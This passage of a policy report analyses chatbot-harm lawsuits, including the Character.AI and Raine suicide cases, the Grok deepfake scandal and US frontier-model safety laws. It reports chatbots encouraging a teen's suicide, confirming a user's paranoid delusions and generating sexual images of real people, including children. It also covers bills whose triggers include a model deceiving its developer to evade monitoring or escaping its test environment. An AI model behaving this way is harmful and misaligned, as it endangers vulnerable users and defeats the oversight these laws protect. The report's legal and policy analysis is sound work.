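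The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out her allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. Sewell was 14 when he downloaded the app, which was rated for ages 12 and over, in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that became romantic and sexual, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He gave up basketball, and his schoolwork suffered. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what she would say if he came home to her right then. The chatbot urged him to come home, and he killed himself moments later.

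Garcia blamed the way the company had built the app. Its characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people. She alleged that Google had known about the danger since 2021, when it declined to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers. Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text".

The defendants replied that the app's output was speech and that the app was not a product. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, as a beer seller had once been allowed to do for the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because games communicate ideas through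 plot, dialogue and interaction. Conway thought the defendants had failed to explain how a language model resembled a game in that respect.

On the other question, she treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged defects.

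Garcia's lawyers celebrated the ruling in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), which describes the core issue as whether the language model behind the app is a defective product. Conway had not decided that question, only that Garcia could try to prove her claims. The defendants had not yet presented evidence. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out, for example, that Conway could not consider anything Google might have done to correct the problems its staff had raised in 2021.

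Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so the ruling in that case will now go untested. Character.AI had already stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, and its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's technology. Lawsuits had therefore helped to bankrupt a company that had never received an order from a safety agency, although its technology will probably survive under other owners.

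### Design or content

Conway's distinction matters because each classification brings in a different body of law. If the harm comes from the design, an injured person can use product defect law, often without having to show that the maker was careless. Under one California test that especially favours the injured person, once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Companies must meet a similar standard for new drugs, but in the California test a jury applies it after somebody has been hurt.

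If the harm comes from the content, the company can invoke the First Amendment and ask a judge to dismiss the case before trial, and perhaps before it has to hand over internal documents. It may also try Section 230, a 1996 provision that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This protects a social network when a stranger posts something cruel, but it fits a chatbot poorly because the company's own software writes the replies. Stan reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. Garcia's case supports that only weakly, because the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was not a product.

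The case for treating chatbot output as speech is stronger than the companies promoting it make it seem. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), in which the free-speech organisation supported an immediate appeal in Garcia's case, warns that without First Amendment protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Private litigants could also force developers to remove ideas they dislike. If a jury awarded millions to the family of a man who had discussed assisted dying with a chatbot, every developer would have a reason to block the subject, even for nurses, novelists and people deciding how to vote on it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research body, argues more simply that a program that answers questions in words seems to be engaged in speech.

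Chatbots have something in common with both books and aeronautical charts, which courts have treated differently. Courts have protected even dangerously wrong information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because it would not treat the ideas in a book as a product. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass.

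The families' best answer is that they object to the chatbots' design rather than to ideas. In a petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers for the plaintiffs in seven suits against OpenAI list the features they blame: humanlike mannerisms, flattery, constant encouragement to continue, availability at all hours, and a memory that stores intimate details. Garcia (2025) similarly complained to the Senate in September 2025 of a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". A company could check ages, shorten the memory or end a conversation that has become dangerous without restricting the subjects adults can read about.

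This answer works well for a missing age check, which is a design choice regardless of what the characters say. It works less well for flattery, because a jury that condemns a chatbot for agreeing too much is partly condemning what it says. The fifteen-year-old's parents would therefore do better to emphasise that the software remembered her fears about her weight, returned to them every night and had no way to stop.

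### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases since

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. They argued that OpenAI could have blocked these conversations because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

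On the day the family sued, OpenAI published plans to improve how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. In its later answer to the court, it denied causing the death, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The misuse argument may fail, because American product liability law generally holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. Causation is a harder problem for the family, because Adam's distress began before he confided in the chatbot and a jury would have to decide what difference the software made.

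In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco granted a petition to coordinate 12 ChatGPT cases under one judge. OpenAI supported the request. Adam's father opposed it, and the order put his case on hold until the new judge took over. Most of the people in these cases were adults. In the five wrongful-death suits discussed in the petition, the dead were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. Politicians usually speak of child safety, but whether a product is defective does not depend on the victim's age.

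In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams had not been talking to ChatGPT. Her executor alleges that the chatbot had convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", and another suit alleges that it confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI has failed to stop the second suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

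None of the coordinated cases had produced a verdict by the autumn of 2026. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced several more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI is also defending three suits in a Florida federal court over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. The question Conway answered provisionally in 2025 therefore remains open, and other judges need not follow her.

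The families borrowed much of their strategy from social media lawsuits, in which lawyers had also challenged the design of the service instead of the posts. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable in March 2026 for harm to minors. Those verdicts do not bind courts in chatbot cases, but they make a trial look riskier to a company deciding whether to settle.

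### When a company promises safety

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it is trying to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued separately on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about products that were harmful.

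This resembles the misbranding charge in the 1906 drug law. An attorney general suing for deception generally has to prove that a company misled the public, which is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. The states cite the age ratings of 12 and 13 that OpenAI claimed for its app, and say it broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A company can stretch "safety" to cover whatever makes it look responsible, but each promise gives prosecutors another standard to hold it to. Companies can avoid this by promising less, as drug sellers could before 1938, so deception law alone cannot make a product safe.

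Most of the harms the states list are physical, such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice, but the list also includes bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data. The states object to "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Governments had mostly treated loss of control as a matter for specialised institutes, but states were now raising it in ordinary state courts as a consumer complaint.

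### California's two bills

California legislators passed two bills in 2025 with quite different definitions of a safe chatbot for children. That October, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, SB 243, and vetoed the other, AB 1064.

SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. An operator must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against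 sexually explicit images. From July 2027, it must report its crisis referrals to the state every year.

The law does not require anyone to prove that a chatbot is safe for children before offering it to them. But a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so families do not have to wait for an official to act. The fifteen-year-old's parents would have some difficulty suing, because the law mentions suicide and self-harm, and a company could argue that encouraging a girl to skip meals is neither.

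AB 1064 would clearly have covered her. It would have prohibited companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including disordered eating, self-harm, violence, drug use and sexually explicit conversation. It also targeted chatbots that prioritized agreeing with the child over the facts or the child's safety.

Newsom objected that restrictions this broad might amount to a ban on minors' use of such tools. He had a point about the test, because language models can say almost anything if a user persists. Few developers could honestly claim that theirs was not foreseeably capable of encouraging a diet. Like the food-additive standard, the bill gave no credit for benefits such as help with homework. Its supporters could reply that toymakers cannot sell a toy with a foreseeable choking hazard just because it is educational.

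### OpenAI and Common Sense Media write a ballot measure

Californians can also make laws by popular vote. After the veto, Common Sense Media, a charity that reviews media for families and had supported AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure with similar restrictions. OpenAI proposed a weaker one. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI committed $10 million to the campaign.

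The joint text required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and submit to independent safety audits. It restricted both advertising aimed at children and chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI was therefore offering to accept duties beyond those in SB 243 while several bereaved families were suing it. Child-safety campaigners objected that the text defined severe harm mainly as physical injury, leaving out much psychological harm, and that it gave families no right to sue under its provisions.

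Common Sense Media could fairly answer that it had obtained audits and age checks from OpenAI, the industry's most prominent company, something the legislature had failed to do. A company also knows what its software can detect. But OpenAI was a defendant in suits about these injuries, and a legal definition of severe harm could influence what judges and juries expected of it. California also lets sponsors withdraw a ballot measure until shortly before it qualifies, so a well-funded proposal gives them influence over legislators writing a rival bill.

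Despite the partnership, Common Sense Media rated OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. It found that the chatbot did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, including in conversations about disordered eating, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026).

### Washington asks questions

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' attention. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry set no safety standard for the companies to meet.

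Members of Congress introduced many bipartisan bills. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) records how far the bills had progressed.

| Bill | What it would do, or does | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after notice | Law since May 2025 |
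| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims sue people who knowingly make or share sexual deepfakes of them | Passed by the Senate |
| AI LEAD Act | Creates a federal right to sue developers and deployers for harm from AI systems | Introduced |
| GUARD Act | Requires chatbots to verify ages and make certain disclosures | Introduced |
| CHAT Act | Requires age verification and protections for minors | Introduced |
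| SAFE BOTs Act | Requires chatbots to tell minors that they are not people and do not give licensed professional advice | Introduced |
| RISE Act | Gives some developers immunity from civil suits if they meet certain conditions | Introduced |

The AI LEAD and RISE Acts would change liability in opposite directions. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that, as of 30 November 2026, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care requiring companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors and publish the results of their safety evaluations. For now, states set the rules, and even the White House's plan to override state AI laws makes an exception for child safety.

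The only statute on the list protects people from images and applies mainly after they are published. Congress found it easier to ban content that almost nobody defends than to decide how chatbots should treat unhappy teenagers.

### Britain's Online Safety Act and Grok

Britain has gone further in writing the content definition of safety into law. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms and search engines to deal with illegal content and to keep children away from some legal material, including anything that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

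The list covers what the fifteen-year-old heard, but Parliament wrote the Act with social networks in mind. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act applies to a chatbot if users can share its output with one another, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. A private conversation with a chatbot that does none of these falls outside the Act. If such a chatbot advised a girl to stop eating, the Act would not apply, although it would cover the same advice posted by a stranger on a forum. Ministers promised in February 2026 to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content, but those duties would still not cover much of what harms children, because it is legal.

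A scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had prompted the promise. Around the New Year, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures in public replies, and some of them showed children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

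That objection was weaker here than it had been against Google's tuning of Gemini. A fake nude picture of a real woman harms her whether or not anyone believes it is real, and a ban on making one suppresses no opinion. In February a British law against creating such images came into force, covering the person who asks for the picture as well as the person who posts it. The European Union chose to ban the systems that generate these images in its Digital Omnibus.

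In the United States, a group of women brought a proposed class action against xAI over sexual deepfakes that Grok had made of them. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused in September 2026 to pause the case or move it to Texas. Section 230 would be an awkward defence for xAI because, although users supplied the photographs and requests, the company's own software made the pictures.

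## Catastrophic risk as a legal definition, 2024 to 2026

American legislators wrote safety bills for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent disasters, so they had to decide how many victims count as a disaster. A product liability suit, by contrast, requires only one injured person. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety laws for frontier models. Congress had not, but its members had drafted several bills, some of which would take the decision about what counts as a disaster away from the states.

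### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Its central term was "critical harm", which covered four kinds of event:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
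- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same toll from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

A harm counted only if the model caused it or materially enabled it. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", and the last item on its list was open-ended, so judges would have had to decide which harms qualified.

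SB 1047 also required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent its model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred the release of a model that did pose one. This safety standard uses the language of negligence law, in which a court asks what a careful person would have done. The developer also needed a way to shut the model down completely and an outside audit every year. If a first violation caused harm, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would be $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

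Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing a trivial job would face strict rules. Habli's view that safety depends on the setting gives this second objection some support, though Wiener's supporters could answer that instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous in any setting.

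Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which kept the computing threshold, so his objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive. The main change was in developers' duties. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists them: large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, publish their risk assessments, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law holds a company to its own published commitments but does not prohibit the release of a model that is too dangerous, so a company can comply by following a lax framework.

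SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

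The bill's casualty threshold was 100 in the July 2025 version and 50 by September. The change extended the law to smaller disasters, but it probably made little difference to what companies test, because they have to estimate the risk in advance and nobody can forecast whether a leaked pathogen would injure 60 people or 110. The threshold matters more after an event, when a company has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report.

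### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, it prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments adopted California's definition, which lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries, but they weakened the law by removing the prohibition and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

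Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On 23 July they introduced a much revised version of its frontier provisions as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, had six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session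 ends in early January 2027.

| Text | Casualties | Damage | Must it be a single incident? | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | No | Weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes by a model, comparable harms |
| RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | 100 or more | $1 billion | No | Weapons, serious crimes by a model |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | More than 50 (100 in July) | More than $1 billion | Yes | Weapons, cyberattack or four named crimes by a model, loss of control |
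| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | As in SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No | Much as in SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |

The laws also define a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. In California, stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring. Of these, only the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. On the post's reading, a company would have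 to report within 72 hours if any model broke out of its test environment, whereas California allows 15 days to report an incident.

The June draft had also counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Users often get chatbots to bypass their safeguards, so officials could have received many reports of minor incidents.

### What the definitions leave out

The words "single incident" rule out adding up separate harms. Suppose a model runs a fraud without supervision and takes $2,000 from each of a million people over a year, for a total of $2 billion. Theft by false pretences is on the list of causes, and the June draft would have covered the fraud. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't settle how to count it, so the company could argue that it was a million small incidents, while officials could argue that one scheme is one incident.

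SB 53's list of causes excludes even more. Suppose 60 teenagers killed themselves after a faulty update made a chatbot encourage them to do it. The families' lawyers might persuade a court that the update was a single incident, but the deaths would still not have a listed cause. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a felony in California, but the only crimes SB 53 lists are murder, assault, extortion and theft. SB 1047 referred more generally to crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which would have given the lawyers a better argument.

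A model's answer also creates no catastrophic risk in law if the same information is already public, for example in a textbook. But SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act both require the public source to be "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its chatbot by showing that a rival's would have given the same answer. The federal bill also excludes falls in share prices, which could easily exceed $1 billion after a frightening but harmless event.

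There is a good case for defining catastrophic risk this narrowly. A company can test whether its model helps with nerve agents, and an inspector can check the test. Neither could do much to test compliance with a duty to prevent all harm. In 2024, Yudkowsky and Albergotti had asked for this kind of separation between catastrophic risks and other harms. But the narrow definition is reasonable only if other laws cover the harms it leaves out, and those laws vary greatly in strength.

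### Four incidents

The table applies the definitions to four imaginary events. It assumes that the developer is large enough for each law to apply.

| Incident | SB 1047, had it passed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, if it passes | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager kills himself after months of talking to a chatbot | No, one death | No | No, but state laws protecting minors would remain | The chatbot's maker, if the family wins in court |
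| A cyberattack causes $400 million of damage | No, below $500 million | Below $1 billion, so not a catastrophe | Below $1 billion, but the developer must report it if it lost control of the model | The attacker, under criminal law; the developer only if a victim can prove fault |
| A pathogen release injures 60 people | Perhaps, since "mass casualties" has no number | Yes, if the injuries are serious and the model gave expert-level help | Yes, if the injuries are serious and the help was not publicly available | Whoever released it; the developer must report the event |
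| Software screens 100,000 job applicants with a racial bias | No | No | No | The employer, under civil-rights law, and possibly the software's maker |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "closely related", so the results under Illinois law would probably be similar. New York's original threshold of 100 would have excluded the pathogen release.

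The $400 million attack is more relevant than the table suggests, because these laws define a risk, which exists before any damage occurs. If a model has just helped cause $400 million of damage, an attack causing over $1 billion is easier to foresee, and the developer would have trouble explaining why its framework did not address one. More cases like the suicide or the biased software would not have the same effect, because they would still not involve any of the causes the laws list.

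The example of the job applicants shows that the cause of a loss can matter more than its size. If 20,000 applicants were denied jobs that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $1.2 billion in wages in the first year, which is above the statutes' dollar threshold. The loss would still fall outside the definition, because the applicants lost earnings rather than property and illegal discrimination is not a listed cause. They would have to sue the employer, or perhaps the supplier. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant proceed against the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

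The frontier laws would do little even for the pathogen's victims. SB 53 gives injured people no right to sue, and the developer would owe no fine under it if it had followed its framework and reported the release on time. To get compensation, the victims would have to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim under older law, as the parents of the fifteen-year-old would. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which companies must prepare, publish and report.

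### Acceptable risk: closer to drugs or to food?

The two federal texts, unlike SB 53, set a tolerable level of catastrophic risk. In almost identical words, both define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This is much closer to the drug standard than to the food standard, under which usefulness cannot make up for harm. A frontier model could carry a known chance of disaster and still be acceptable if it were useful enough.

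As a rough example, suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year, and the assessor values a human life at $10 million, a little below the figures that American agencies use. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then cost $10 billion, so the model would pass even if such an accident were certain to happen every year.

Now suppose the model also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion, so the model would fail. Under this formula, a model that kills many people every year can pass, yet be rejected over a tiny probability that nobody knows how to measure. The bill does not instruct assessors to put a dollar value on lives, and they could reasonably give deaths much more weight. But its definition would allow this method, and it would allow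 more risk from a popular model than from an obscure one.

Drug law avoids some of these results because the manufacturer must prove a drug's benefits, and the patients who bear the risk are mostly those it might cure. "Anticipated" benefits, by contrast, do not have to be shown in a trial. A general-purpose model has no single use, and people infected by a pathogen developed using the model may never have used it themselves. The FRONTIER Act also gives no one a veto like the FDA's.

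The bill relies instead on private "independent verification organizations", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer would have to hire one only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were acceptable and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do.

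The bill has penalties for refusing access, failing to report or misleading officials, but none specifically for falling short of the acceptable level. It directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when correction becomes mandatory, and much would depend on those rules. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another LessWrong post, compares the June draft's version of this system to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounts under which auditors check a company's internal controls. Weighing benefits against risks sets no minimum, and the post warns that such checks drift towards box-ticking when the standard behind them lacks one.

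Verifiers would also be hard to hold responsible, because an injured person could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few firms might want to vouch for a model that could kill thousands, but it would also mean that a careless verifier mainly risked losing its licence.

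The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, just as the government bore the burden of proof when it tried to condemn bleached flour. The power depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, so it would not cover a model that officials expected to kill 40 people.

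### Preemption: who gets to define

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them. A ceiling would settle both which definition of catastrophic risk applies and who may change it.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump instead tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order on national AI policy. An order cannot repeal a state law, so it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws.

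The order treated some harms as more legitimate grounds for state regulation than others. It criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the ground that the law might force models to give false answers. But the proposed bill would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI. States that wanted to keep their rules therefore had a reason to present them as child protection. That description fits a ban on sexual conversations with minors better than it fits rules on suicide, since most of the people in the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits were adults.

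The June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sorts the affected laws into groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, turning their main duties into national ones that state attorneys general could help to enforce. It would simply override a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another that requires labels in AI-generated images. Product liability claims and rules on how companies deploy AI products would survive. DLA Piper's *US Federal* analysis reached a similar conclusion about laws on companion chatbots.

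The sponsors then spent seven weeks taking comments and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from regulating developers on only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how companies manage them, and incident reports. It expressly preserves state laws that protect minors, including those on self-harm and age checks. But it drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would last unless Congress changed it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI still called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting some flaws.

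Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies cannot build a different model for every state. That is a strong argument against fifty conflicting definitions, but California and New York already use nearly the same one. Opponents mostly argue that if evidence later showed that 50 casualties was too high a threshold, or that a new kind of disaster belonged on the list, a state could not extend its reporting duties, and Congress might take years to do so.

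In September 2026, while senators worked on their own framework, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, asked for a federal floor and for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, because a shared definition of catastrophe achieves little if each company chooses its own precautions.

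Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. It too would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and it would give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The disagreement over preemption therefore does not simply follow party lines.

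### Judges and ambiguous words

Someone will have to interpret any definition Congress writes. For forty years, under the 1984 case *Chevron*, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must use their independent judgment about what a law means. They may consider an agency's view and experience, but they need not accept its reading.

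The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control" or "single incident", which leaves both open to dispute. It also prohibits states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which could mean obligations created after the Act or any that go beyond it. Under the first reading, California could keep enforcing SB 53. Trahan's office says the clause targets SB 53, but a court could decide that the wording does not cover it.

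Suppose a model has helped with three attacks in a month, which together seriously injured 60 people. The Secretary expects more such attacks and suspends the model. The company objects that no single incident injured more than 50 people or is likely to. Under *Chevron*, the Secretary could have won by showing that it was reasonable to treat the attacks as one incident. Now a judge would decide what "single incident" means. The judge would still defer to the Secretary on the evidence, because the bill lets a court overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

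Congress can give officials more discretion by expressly delegating decisions to them, and *Loper Bright* requires judges to respect such a delegation within its limits. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department update key definitions. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and for the verifiers' assessments. It also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Officials could therefore exempt companies as the technology changed, but could not extend the law to cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. Newsom had raised this problem in 2024.

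This leaves an AI regulator with less freedom than the FDA had when the Supreme Court adopted its Commissioner's reading of "safe" in the laetrile case. An official who offered their own reading of "catastrophic risk" would have to convince a judge that it was the best reading of the statute. *Loper Bright* does not bind California's courts when they interpret California law, so they could read "single incident" in SB 53 differently from a federal judge applying the same two words.

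## Who decides whether a model is safe enough: companies, evaluators and officials, 2023 to 2026

The state laws on frontier models define a catastrophe but mostly leave each developer to decide how much risk of one is acceptable. The largest developers make that decision under policies they wrote and can rewrite. Outside evaluators have seen part of the evidence, with the companies' permission. Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced when companies may release some models, using criteria it has not published.

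### How a company sets its own standard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's if-then commitments required the company to add stricter safeguards if a model gained a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic's post introducing the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026).

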